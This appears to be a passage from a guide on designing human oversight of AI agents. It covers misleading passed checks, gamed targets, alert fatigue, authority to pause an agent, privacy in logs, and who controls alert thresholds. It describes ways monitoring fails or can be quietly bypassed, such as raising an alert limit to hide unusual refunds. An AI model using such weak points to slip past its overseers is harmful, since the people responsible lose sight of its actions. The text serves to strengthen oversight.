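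A passed check can mislead people even when the check works. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden fault. The faulty code passed the automatic checks, and the instructions had warned participants that these covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

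In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than the required checks, but often the extra checking couldn't have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges and ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this. To find the fault, somebody had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

A green light should therefore appear with a note of what was checked and what wasn't. For the tenant agent, the screen could read "Refunds match the payment service's list, checked at 03.00. Not checked: whether refused refunds should have been paid." Dissanayake and colleagues suggest this kind of display but haven't tested it. The extra text makes the screen slower to read, and somebody has to update the text whenever a check changes.

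Visible failures made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it is still a reason to schedule the next check instead of relying on everyone to remember the last incident.

### Targets and alerts

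Clerks can meet a target for answering approval requests by rushing, and staff can meet a target for fewer incidents by reporting fewer of them. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI's output quickly.

The usual remedy is to show each target with a second figure that gets worse when people game the first. Response times can appear next to the share of planted errors that the clerks caught. Incident counts can appear next to the share of incidents that tenants discovered before the staff did. This takes more sampling and gives the board two numbers that may conflict. Most figures would be better without a target.

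Alerts have a different problem, which is that most of them may be false. Suppose the tenant agent sends 1,500 emails and refunds in a month, and three of them are wrong. A check that catches all three but also flags 2% of the others will produce about 33 alerts, 30 of them false. After a few weeks of this, Brandt will start to close them unread. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) warns that highlighting every potentially critical event can overload people who monitor delivery drones, or make them rely on the alarms in the wrong way.

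Security teams have struggled with too many alerts for years. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on the problem. The methods it covers include filtering out unimportant alerts, ranking the rest and grouping related ones. Grouping would turn the forty refund alerts on the night of a boiler failure into one. The software may filter out an alert that matters, so somebody should read a sample of the suppressed alerts each month. Board members should get alerts on their phones so rarely that they remember the last one.

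### Readers who can see but not act

Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility without the means to prevent harm gives an illusion of control, and they list five conditions for monitoring and intervening. The information must be available, and the person must notice it, interpret it correctly, and be able to act. The circumstances must also allow the action.

The chair's Friday screen meets the first condition, and it also meets the next two if it is well sorted and plainly worded. The last two depend on things outside the screen. If only the managing director may order a pause and is on a plane until Sunday, the chair can only watch. The same gap exists in government. Only one of the six German officials named a body in their organisation that dealt specifically with AI and had formal authority, although data protection and security staff could often veto projects.

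Every alert should go to one named person, with a deputy, and list what that person may do. Sending it to two people as equals can be worse than sending it to one. In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that it would become unclear which of two official overseers was responsible. The association would have to pay somebody to be on call, and a person who may stop an agent without asking will sometimes stop it for no good reason.

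### What the display gives away

A log can expose people by accident. Vu and colleagues' sample log includes a customer's first name next to his coffee order, and Cheng and colleagues' includes the email address of the person who started the agent. A coffee order is harmless, but the same fields in the tenant agent's log might record an illness or an unpaid bill.

The dashboard can show tenant numbers instead of names, require a reason before anyone opens a conversation, and record who opened it. This slows down an investigation by a few minutes, which matters little on most days but is annoying during an incident. The board should know that the website agent can reach the whole database, but only the technician needs to know which file holds the password.

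The dashboard also collects data about staff. To measure how carefully clerks review refunds, the association has to record how long each clerk takes. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) goes further and proposes using the oversight software to measure its operators' mental load, so that work goes to people with attention to spare. That could keep difficult cases away from a tired clerk at the end of a shift, but it would also give a manager a minute-by-minute record of who is flagging.

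Showing managers only team totals would protect the clerks but hide any clerk who approves everything in three seconds. A reasonable compromise is to show each clerk their own figures and let a manager see them only after that clerk has missed several planted errors. The association should agree this with the clerks before it starts measuring, because clerks who learn about it afterwards may well find ways to look busy.

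The dashboard also gives power to whoever controls its settings. A technician who raises the alert limit for daily refunds from €400 to €4,000 can hide a night of unusually high refunds from everyone else, perhaps just to get some sleep. The board should set the important limits itself and see a list of every change to them. This will take the board a few minutes each quarter, and the technician will sometimes have to wait for permission to silence an alarm that everybody knows is false.
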